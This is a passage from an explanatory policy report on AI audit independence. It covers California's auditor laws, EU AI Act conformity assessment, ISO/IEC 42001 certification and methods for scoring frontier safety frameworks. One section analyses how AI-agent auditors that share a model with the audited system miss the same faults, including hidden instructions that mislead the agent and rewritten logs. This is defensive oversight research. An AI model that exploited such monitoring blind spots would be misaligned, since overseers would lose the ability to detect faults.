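Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully and that far fewer plants received false reports of compliance. The plants also reduced their pollution. This matters because better audits could have recorded the same pollution more accurately without reducing it. A plausible explanation is that a plant has little reason to pay for cleaner equipment while it can pass an audit without it.

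AI developers also often choose and pay the firms that audit them, so the experiment gives a reason to worry about their audits too. The problem is probably worse in this smaller market, because there are only a dozen or so published frameworks to audit and a specialist firm can't have many clients. An auditor with 40 equally profitable clients loses 2.5 per cent of her income if one leaves, while an auditor with four loses 25 per cent.

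A small market also makes the problem harder to fix. A regulator that wants to assign auditors at random needs a pool of qualified firms. If only three firms could audit Developer A, and one had helped write its framework while another was bidding for a contract with it, the regulator could assign only the third. But scarcity also gives auditors some bargaining power. A developer that dismisses one of only two credible auditors must hire the other, and its customers may ask why it switched.

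Checking the auditors would work for some commitments but not others. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit. A second auditor could confirm from the logs that Developer A tested a model four days late. But if two auditors disagreed about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimise" a risk, the regulator couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which had been too lenient. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it can't show how large the effect would be among a handful of AI companies with vague commitments.

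### California's two laws

In September 2026, California adopted two laws that set conditions for people who audit AI systems. Neither obliges a developer to commission an audit.

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a page in the Californian news organisation's legislation database. The state's Government Operations Agency must set up the register by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an audit of the controls behind such a framework would probably be covered.

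Registered auditors have to follow several rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that one would reasonably expect to impair her independence or objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit is not enough by itself to count as such an interest.
- She may not evaluate her own work, including any process or control that she materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
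- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had a material role in the matter under audit.

These rules deal mainly with self-interest, self-review and familiarity. The rules on self-review would probably have kept SaferAI from auditing the controls in G42's framework if SaferAI had materially designed them, though a comparison of published documents is not a covered audit. The rules cover intimidation less thoroughly. They prohibit audit firms from punishing employees who report the firm's violations to the state, but no comparable rule stops a client from threatening the firm.

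The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of the bill's original version, describes a ban on auditors joining a client within 12 months of completing its audit. The final text has no such ban, so an auditor could finish her work on Developer A on Friday and ask the company for a job on Monday. The prospect of that job might make her more lenient during the audit.

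The auditor must give the client a report that covers, among other things, whether the client has followed its internal safety standards within the scope of the audit, and any gaps in the evidence. The law does not require the report to be published. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards. If an auditor breaks the law, the agency can remove her from the register after giving her notice and a chance to respond, and can refer the case to the Attorney General.

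The second law covers a more select group, "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and develop procedures for suspending them. Companies, universities and non-profits can all apply. *SB 813* (2026), published by the legislation-tracking service GovBuddy, contains the text that the governor approved on 9 September.

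The law separates conflicts of interest from independence, much as ISO/IEC does. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest. The organisation may take market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that tie the payment to the results. The agency must also consider whether the organisation is independent of that company in its operations and management, and whether it draws its conclusions free from the company's control.

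A ban on tying payment to results prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still pay the same fee for a critical report and hire a more lenient firm the following year. Both laws let the client choose its auditor, which was one of the main features of the old system in Gujarat.

Under an earlier version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model that caused an injury, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, although they could have argued that it rewarded careful work. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. This weakens the incentive to look for a lenient examiner, and perhaps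 also the incentive to hire any examiner at all.

Much depends on rules that the agency has yet to write. Under AB 1405, it sets the registration fees and may adopt further standards on independence and competence, and it could also clarify which interests disqualify an auditor. Under SB 813, it must develop the designation criteria with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed SB 813 partly because it considered the safeguards for the verifiers' competence and credibility inadequate. One can't fully judge that objection until the criteria exist, although the final text gives the agency a minimum list to consider. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicts that more rules on AI audits will follow.

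### When AI agents do part of the audit

An audit firm could meet all these conditions and still read Developer A's records with an AI agent, a system that uses tools and acts with limited supervision. If the agent runs on Developer A's own model, it may overlook the same mistakes as the system it is checking, even though the firm is independent of the company.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, set out the problem with a simple formula. Suppose the company's agent and the auditor's agent each miss a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is:

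*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Two agents that each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only 1 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but 10 per cent if their misses coincide perfectly, in which case the second agent adds nothing. A panel of *n* agents whose misses have a correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a huge panel is equivalent to no more than two. Using several suppliers doesn't solve the problem either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

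A proposal published in September 2026 replaces a yes-or-no statement about independence with three grades. The first covers who controls the auditor, the second covers the technology the auditor shares with the party it audits, and the third covers the evidence.

| Grade | Party | Model and tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators or the agent review themselves | Same model version, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent's own account |
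| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider could rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes, with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, or exact checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware that also guards against fabrication at the start |

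An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades for party, model and evidence. If Developer A pays an outside firm to audit it, the firm gets a 2 for party. If the firm's agent uses the same model and tools as the system it examines, and reads logs that Developer A could rewrite, it gets 0 for model and 1 for evidence, so the overall grade is 0. The same firm could reach grade 2 if it used another supplier's model and tools and signed, witnessed records. A person who repeats the important checks herself also avoids the shared-model problem for those checks. METR's investigation had the shared-model problem too, because METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

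Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often different arrangements would find and report faults that the company's agent had missed. They consider four kinds of fault, including a hidden instruction that misleads the agent and an operator who rewrites a log. An internal team with a same-family agent and ordinary logs would find and report 5.9 per cent of two kinds and none of the other two. An outside firm that used the client's own model family with tamper-evident records would find and report 8.9 per cent of the faults it was worst at finding. For an internal team with different technology and the strongest records, that figure would be 51.6 per cent, which suggests that changing the model can matter more than bringing in an outside auditor.

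These figures follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, as they make clear, and nobody has measured them in real audits. They assume that an outside firm paid by its client reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds, which looks optimistic in light of the Gujarat experiment. If such a firm reported only 30 per cent, its rate for the hardest faults, even with different technology and the strongest records, would fall from 77.3 to about 26 per cent. Who pays the auditor would then matter much more than their results suggest.

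The overall grade can also mislead. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team with top marks for technology and evidence gets an overall grade of only 1, yet it outperforms an outside firm with a 2 in every column, 51.6 to 45.8 per cent on the hardest faults. Readers therefore need all three grades. Even good grades for evidence don't guarantee that the evidence is complete. A tamper-proof log of five models won't reveal a sixth that Developer A never entered, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

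Only the first column measures independence in ISO/IEC's sense. The second covers shared errors and the third covers the reliability of records, and an auditor that nobody controls can have problems with both. The grades are still useful because a report that only calls an audit "independent" gives readers no information about either problem.

### Outsiders with a stake in the verdict

Under ISO/IEC's categories, people outside a company aren't necessarily independent of it. Investors in a product and advertisers who promote it count as first parties when they examine it. Consumer organisations can be second parties because they represent users, and so can regulators who enforce consumer protection laws.

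Even a third party may want a particular result. Suppose a campaign group wants the government to ban models like Developer A's, and it examines whether the company kept its testing promise. The group accepts no money from Developer A, and nobody at the company can edit its report, so it is independent. If it doesn't represent users, it could also qualify as a third party. But finding that the company broke its promise would help the group's campaign and perhaps its fundraising, so there is reason to doubt its impartiality. The same doubt applies to a rival developer that would gain customers from a bad report.

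A finding can be true even if the group that made it has a stake in the verdict. If the campaign group obtains the logs and shows that Developer A tested a model four days after release, anyone with the same records can confirm it. The group's motives matter more when it chooses what to publish or interprets a vague promise. It could examine five developers and report only on the two that did badly, or set a pass mark for safeguards after seeing the results. Readers can guard against this by asking how many companies the group examined, when it fixed its criteria and whether the companies had a chance to correct mistakes.

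AB 1405 might exclude such a group from covered audits, because its ban extends beyond financial interests to any "other interest" that one would expect to impair objectivity. The text doesn't specify whether a political aim counts. The agency could settle this in its rules, but it would then also have to decide how to treat an auditor who has publicly argued that models like Developer A's are safe.

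## What a conformity assessment is

ISO/IEC defines a conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The assessor may instead show that the object does not fulfil them. The assessor doesn't need to be independent, or even an outsider.

For Developer A's testing promise, the object of the assessment could be the past year's five models or the company's release process. A finding about the five models covers only those models. If the assessor examines the release process instead, the finding also applies to models the company hasn't built yet, so the assessor needs evidence that the process will keep working.

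Every conformity assessment follows a scheme, which is a set of rules that describes what is being assessed, identifies the requirements it must meet and provides the method for assessing it. According to ISO/IEC's 2025 draft guide to such schemes, a scheme need not be used more than once or written down. The guide also describes a trade-off in how detailed the rules are. General rules suit many cases, but two assessors may apply them so differently that people trust one result more than the other. Detailed rules produce consistent results but cover fewer cases and can delay improvements. Anyone who writes a scheme for AI safety frameworks will have to choose between general and detailed rules while the tests are still changing.

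### From selection to surveillance

ISO/IEC divides conformity assessment into a series of functions. Suppose Developer A's compliance staff want to assess whether the five models met the testing promise.

The assessors begin with selection, which means planning and preparation. They decide to examine all five models instead of a sample, list the test logs and server records they will need, and choose the version of the framework that contains the requirement.

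The next step is determination, in which the examiners gather information on whether the models fulfil the requirement. ISO/IEC lists inspection as well as testing. In an inspection, the examiner compares an object with detailed requirements, or uses professional judgement to compare it with general ones. An experienced security engineer could therefore assess whether safeguards meet a requirement as loose as "sufficiently minimise the risk".

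ISO/IEC also separates verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Developer A's staff can verify that the company tested a model before release, but they can only validate a claim that the safeguards it plans for next year's model will withstand attack. Safety frameworks contain many claims of the second kind because developers write the frameworks partly for models that don't exist yet.

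Someone then reviews whether the selection and determination were suitable, adequate and effective. She might ask whether the staff overlooked a model or mistook planned test dates for actual ones. The decision, which follows from her review, is the conclusion that the evidence does or does not demonstrate fulfilment. The draft guide calls it the defining activity of conformity assessment. For Developer A the decision is negative, because the company tested one model four days late.

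A positive decision can lead to attestation, which means issuing a statement of conformity. Developer A has no positive decision covering all five models, but it could narrow the object of the assessment to the four it tested on time and issue a truthful statement about those. A reader of the statement "our models meet our testing requirement" would have to find out which models the company meant.

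The last function, surveillance, repeats some of the earlier work so that the statement stays valid. Some schemes instead give the statement an expiry date, after which the assessor has to start again. The draft guide recommends considering surveillance for objects that can change significantly over time, and doing enough of it to counteract incentives to stop fulfilling the requirements. Both reasons apply to AI developers. If Developer A issued a statement about its release process in January, it might have two new models, a revised framework and a different head of testing by June. Commercial pressure to skip a test would probably be greatest just before an important release.

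### Where an audit fits

An audit can serve as the determination step of a conformity assessment. The audit of Developer A's logs becomes part of one if someone reviews the auditor's findings and decides whether they show that Developer A met the requirements. If the company only wants the auditor's report, it can stop there. A conformity assessment can also do without an audit, as when a manufacturer relies on laboratory tests to show that a kettle meets an electrical safety standard.

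The auditor could report that four tests were on time and one was late, but a statement of conformity is either issued or not. A company that is late with one test and a company that never tests both go without a statement, and outsiders may not be able to tell either from a company that never sought one.

A statement of conformity can also cover an entire object, including parts that nobody sampled, whereas test results apply only to the items tested. In the earlier example, a company has 100 models, five of which were tested late. An auditor whose sample of 20 missed all five could truthfully report that she found no late tests in her sample. A certifier who relied on her report to state that all 100 conformed would be wrong.

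### Declaration, certification and accreditation

The name of an attestation depends on who issues it and what it concerns.

| Who issues the statement | What it concerns | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Its own product, process or organisation | Declaration | Developer A states that its release process meets its testing requirement |
| Someone with a user's interest | Something they use or may buy | No special name | The hospital confirms that a model's test records meet its purchasing rules |
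| A third party | A product, process, organisation or person | Certification | An independent firm states that Developer A's release process meets the requirement |
| An accreditation body | An organisation that assesses others | Accreditation | A national body states that the independent firm is competent and impartial |

Developer A's own employees could carry out every step and sign the declaration. If the head of testing signed it without anyone checking the logs, it would not be an attestation, because it would not be based on a review or a decision. A customer who received only the signed page couldn't tell whether it was an attestation, because the wording could be the same either way.

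Certification involves a third party and usually a contract. The draft guide recommends that schemes use legally enforceable agreements to control certificates and marks, including what a company must do when a certificate is no longer valid. Nobody outside Developer A can control its declaration in this way unless a law or contract allows it. ISO/IEC cautions that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee. A hospital that wants compensation if a certified model fails therefore has to include that term in its own contract.

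Accreditation applies to the assessor, so Developer A could hire an accredited firm without being accredited itself. Accreditation also covers only specific activities. A firm accredited to certify quality management in car factories has not demonstrated that it can judge a cyber test.

### The AI Act's narrower meaning

The EU's AI Act defines "conformity assessment" more narrowly than ISO/IEC does. Under Article 3, it is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, gives the current wording. The Act's requirements cover matters such as risk management, data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, while ISO/IEC allows any stated requirement. An examination of Developer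 A's testing promise could therefore be a conformity assessment under ISO/IEC's definition but not under the Act's.

An AI system can be high-risk because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires a third-party assessment. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the eight areas. The provider of a high-risk system must complete the conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

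The provider's route to conformity assessment depends on the system's use. The European Commission's *Article 43* governs the Annex III areas. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the rules for products and postponed the requirements.

| Use of the system | Who carries out the assessment | Requirements apply from |
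|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
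| Products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, then, providers assess their own systems. The procedure, which the Act calls internal control, is short. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider does three things:

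- It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
- It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
- It verifies that the design and development process, and the plans for monitoring the system after its launch, are consistent with the documentation.

If the result is positive, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking to indicate that the system conforms. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a declaration, since no outsider has to look at the system first. The authorities can investigate later, and a provider that got the assessment wrong may face penalties. This makes the procedure more enforceable than a voluntary declaration, but the outside check may come months after people start using the system, or not at all.

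A notified body is an organisation designated to carry out third-party assessments under EU law. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assessing a biometric system examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. Article 43 normally lets the provider choose any notified body, which raises the same problem as in Gujarat, where polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors. But if the biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

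The Omnibus added another exception that could affect frontier developers. Suppose Developer A uses its own general-purpose model to build a tool that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces, and the tool needs a third-party assessment. The EU's AI Office is responsible for that assessment, and the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. Developer A still pays the notified body directly but doesn't choose it.

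For products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the existing product law, and the assessor adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment if they have applied harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option under the Omnibus if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. An AI component doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. Machinery is no longer in this group, and the Commission will instead write AI requirements into the separate machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

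If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, the system needs a new conformity assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after launch, as long as the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

### Harmonised standards and the new dates

The Act's requirements are fairly general, so a provider that assesses itself has to decide what they mean for its product. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to reduce this uncertainty. Once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it fulfils the requirements the standard covers. If a standard covered accuracy but not human oversight, a maker of recruitment software could rely on it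 for accuracy but would still have to justify its approach to oversight.

A presumption is weaker than proof, because an authority can still show that a system that follows the standard does not comply with the law. But a provider that follows the standard is in a much better position than one that devised its own method.

For biometric systems, standards also determine who may carry out the assessment. A provider must go to a notified body if it has applied only part of a harmonised standard, or if no standard exists and the Commission hasn't adopted common specifications, which can substitute for one. The rule is sensible because an outside assessor is most useful when nobody has agreed on the details of the requirement.

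In the other seven areas, providers assess their own systems even if there is no standard to follow. A provider of credit-scoring software, for example, both interprets the requirements and judges whether its system meets them. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these areas by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available.

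The EU postponed the requirements partly because of the shortage of standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Article 43 is in a different section of the Act, and the EU left that section's starting date at August 2026. This makes little practical difference, because the requirements a provider would assess its system against don't yet bind anyone.

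Systems that reach the market before the relevant date may be exempt from the procedure for much longer. A company that starts selling a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 can keep selling copies of the same type and model without assessing it under the Act, unless it significantly changes the design after the deadline. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not they change the design.

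### Does a loan system need an outside assessment?

In the Fortune article *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) reported that AI systems need an "external" conformity assessment before going on the market if organisations use them to underwrite loans, decide on social benefits or determine medical care. He added that some people take this requirement, together with the Code of Practice, to imply a need for independent auditors.

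A software company that sells a credit-scoring system to banks will assess the system's conformity itself. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a civil liberties group's reproduction of the high-risk list, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness under point 5, essential services. For points 2 to 8, Article 43 prescribes internal control, a procedure that expressly does not involve a notified body.

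Social benefits also fall under point 5, so Kahn's second example has the same problem. His third is partly right. Software that decides whether a patient is eligible for publicly funded healthcare comes under point 5 too, and its provider uses internal control. Software that diagnoses illness may be a medical device, in which case the manufacturer follows medical device law and often needs a notified body. If a product is both a medical device and an Annex III system, the medical device procedure takes priority under the Omnibus.

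The new list of codes for notified bodies confirms this. A notified body applying for designation has to specify the types of system it can assess. For Annex III, the list has codes only for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. It has no code for credit scoring, because notified bodies have no role there.

Kahn is right that these systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, but wrong to call it "external". The company that sells the software checks its own documentation and decides whether it is good enough. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the result. A loan applicant who sees that a bank's software has "passed its EU conformity assessment" might think that an independent expert had looked for errors that could lead the bank to refuse her a mortgage.

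### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Developer A's main products fall outside this procedure because they are general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own systems. Article 3 ties conformity assessment to the requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the obligations for general-purpose models are in a different chapter. Developer A can therefore release a model with advanced cyber capabilities in the EU without a conformity assessment, certificate or CE marking, but it must still comply with that other chapter.

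The law draws this line between models and systems because a high-risk classification depends largely on the intended use. The same model could write birthday poems or rank job applicants. If a software company turns it into a recruitment tool, the tool is a high-risk system and the software company, as its provider, must assess it. Developer A must agree in writing with the software company on the information and technical access needed for the assessment. If Developer A sells the recruitment tool under its own name, Developer A must do the assessment.

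In either case the assessor examines the recruitment tool. She might check whether it discriminates against older applicants, but she has no reason to test whether the underlying model can help someone attack a power grid. Every product built on the model could therefore pass without anyone examining the severe risks that safety frameworks address.

For the most advanced models, the Code of Practice partly fills the gap. Signing it shows only that a developer has committed to follow its measures. A developer that signed the code and then ignored it would still be a signatory but could not demonstrate compliance.

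Signing also brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union describes the codes as having limited legal effect and giving no presumption of conformity. Developer A can cite its work under the code as evidence, but nobody has to presume that the work is sufficient.

The Commission, advised by a board of national representatives, must assess whether the code covers the Act's obligations for general-purpose models and publish the result. Because the assessment covers only the code's text, a positive result does not show whether any particular signatory complies. Readers can easily confuse "the Commission found the code adequate" with "the Commission found Developer A compliant", particularly in a company's press release.

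According to Kahn, the code requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access to test them. ISO/IEC calls this kind of testing determination. It might show, for example, that a model solves 30 per cent of a set of cyber tasks. But no third party then has to decide whether the developer fulfils the code and issue a statement of its decision, so an evaluator's name in a model's documentation is not a certificate of compliance.

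### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI developers can obtain a third-party certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The certifier examines the company's AI management system. The certificate is easy to mistake for a safety certificate because the standard's title refers to artificial intelligence and the certifier is independent.

Under the standard, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, choose measures to deal with them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certifier assessing Developer A might ask who can approve a release, whether the company has assessed the risk of cyber misuse and what happens when a test produces a worrying result. She would look for records showing that staff follow these procedures.

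ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for organisations that certify any kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including what the audit team needs to know about AI. An accreditation body can assess a certifier against both standards. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited firm, so a customer should check who accredited the certifier and what the accreditation covers.

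In management system certification, auditors examine the system, a step called determination. The certifier then reviews their findings, makes a decision and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with surveillance audits during that time. The certificate is a third-party attestation based on an audit, and it is backed by accreditation if the certifier is accredited. This procedure is far more demanding than a declaration.

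But the requirements are about management, and the company makes many of the important choices itself, including which criteria separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. One developer might decide to hold back any model that solves 40 per cent of its cyber tasks, while another tolerates 80 per cent. Both could obtain a certificate if they had reached their figures through a proper process and acted on them. The certifier can criticise a company that has no criteria or ignores them, but the standard sets no maximum level of cyber capability for the certifier to enforce.

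The company also decides which parts of its business the management system covers. A certificate for Developer A's customer service tools might leave out the team that trains its frontier models. Within that scope, the company can omit controls listed in the standard's annex if it justifies the omission in a document called the statement of applicability.

A developer can even break a promise and keep its certificate. Suppose Developer A's certified management system includes the rule about testing before release, and the surveillance auditor finds the model that the company tested four days late. She records a nonconformity. The certifier's response depends on how serious it is, but the company can normally keep its certificate if it finds the cause and corrects it. The certificate on its website would look no different. Letting the company keep it is reasonable for a management system,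 since a well-run organisation also makes mistakes and the standard is meant to ensure that it learns from them.

The certificate doesn't replace an assessment under the AI Act either. If Developer A sells a recruitment tool, it has to show that the tool itself meets the Act's requirements, and evidence about the company's management can cover only part of that. An international standard also brings no presumption of conformity unless the EU has adopted it as a harmonised standard and published its reference.

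For a hospital deciding whether to run one of Developer A's models, the certificate is still evidence that someone at the company is responsible for AI risks and that an outsider has checked whether the procedures exist and operate. The hospital should ask for the scope of the certificate and the statement of applicability to find out whether those procedures cover the model it wants to run. It also needs the test results to find out what an attacker could do with the model.

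## How structured comparisons of published commitments work

The hospital might want to know how Developer A's promises compare with those of other developers before it asks for any records. Researchers can answer this with a structured comparison of published documents, which doesn't require the companies' permission. The results depend on several choices, starting with whose documents the researchers read.

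### Companies, documents and dates

For their SaferAI comparison, Stelling and colleagues assessed only companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. The median score of 18 per cent therefore excludes six signatories that hadn't published one. Scoring those six as zero would lower the median to 13.5 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly for the capability of their models, which it judged from a public leaderboard in April 2026. It also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It could therefore give low grades for safety frameworks to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which had a full framework.

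Researchers then decide which documents count. In its first assessment, in 2024, SaferAI used everything the companies had published, including research papers. It later switched to frameworks alone, partly because large companies publish far more than small ones, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether the company still does it. But under this rule, a company loses points if it does good work and describes it only outside its framework.

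The cut-off date matters because companies keep rewriting their frameworks. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 per cent, for version 2.2 of its policy, dated May 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has separate sections on risk reports and external review, so the old score doesn't apply to it. SaferAI updated its ratings again that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anyone citing a score therefore needs to give the edition.

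| Comparison | Material |
|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Twelve frameworks, including xAI's draft |
| METR, December 2025 | Twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 |
| SaferAI, 2024 | All public documents of the companies it assessed |
| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's version 2.2 |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and five companies' survey answers |

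### Writing the questions

The criteria in a comparison can be broad or narrow. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes seven broad criteria, divided into 21 indicators, and grades from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that a broad criterion such as "robustness" leaves open which practices would satisfy it, so they wrote a checklist for each of their 65 criteria. One criterion requires a framework to state explicitly, for each area of risk, the maximum risk the company is willing to accept (its risk tolerance). The framework can do this with a figure, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, or by describing an unacceptable scenario.

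Scores depend heavily on where the criteria come from. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, scored companies' policies against 42 practices that the UK government had set out in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The best company met 82 per cent of them. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the highest-scoring company got 34 per cent. The lower score doesn't mean that the policies got worse, because the government had collected practices for AI companies, whereas Stelling and colleagues used what they call an aspirational benchmark.

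### Describing without scoring

The next step is coding, in which a researcher finds the passages relevant to each question and puts them into categories. Suppose the question is whether a company commits to testing for cyber capabilities before release. Developer A writes that it will test every model, while Developer B writes that it "may test models where appropriate". If the only categories are "present" and "absent", both companies get the same code. A third category for discretionary wording would separate them.

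METR's comparison records only whether each framework contains a given element. METR drew its categories from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024, then checked nine newer frameworks for the same elements in its March 2025 edition. This makes the documents easy to compare, but it favours companies that wrote theirs like the first three. If a later framework contained a useful measure that none of those three had, METR's table would have no row for it.

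METR also prints the passages behind its codes, which helps because the wording varies between companies. OpenAI and xAI both count as having capability thresholds, but OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its "High" threshold, while xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize".

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements in METR's December table. Stelling and colleagues gave these six companies scores from 18 to 34 per cent. Ranking companies by their number of METR elements would therefore miss most of the differences that SaferAI found, though METR never offered its table as a ranking.

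A count can also stay the same while the companies included in it change. METR found nine frameworks that covered the timing of evaluations in both March and December 2025, but by December Meta had joined the list and xAI had left it. xAI had replaced its draft in the meantime, which may explain why it left the list. But a code can change either because a company rewrote its text or because a researcher read the same text differently. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to compare both versions of the document under the same coding rules.

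### Agreement between coders

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people might score the same passage differently. One way to measure the problem is to have two coders classify the same passages separately. Suppose they sort 40 passages into firm and discretionary commitments, with these invented results:

| | Second coder: firm | Second coder: discretionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
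| First coder: firm | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| First coder: discretionary | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 passages, or 80 per cent. That sounds good, but they would often agree even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. The first coder calls 35 per cent of the passages firm and the second calls 25 per cent firm. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would both have chosen "firm" for 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75 per cent of the passages and "discretionary" for 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75 per cent. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 57.5 per cent. With *pₒ* for the observed agreement and *pₑ* for the expected agreement, kappa is:

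*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.53, the coders have achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. They would next review the eight disputed passages. Perhaps the first coder treats "we aim to test every model" as firm and the second doesn't. They could write a rule for such sentences and then code new passages.

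Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every document gets the same code. Suppose two coders look for a process for discovering new kinds of risk in twelve frameworks, and each finds one, but in different frameworks. They agree on ten of the twelve, or 83 per cent, yet kappa is −0.09. This problem is relevant to some of SaferAI's criteria, on which nearly every company scored zero. Publishing the table of codes along with kappa helps readers see what produced the number. For a scale with several levels, researchers can use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between scores of 0 and 90 per cent as worse than one between 25 and 50 per cent.

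At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed everything. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This process can remove careless errors, but it doesn't produce the two separate sets of judgements needed to calculate kappa. It also doesn't show that people outside the team would give the same scores. Two outside researchers could test that by scoring, say, 100 of the company-criterion pairs before seeing SaferAI's scores.

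### Scores and weights

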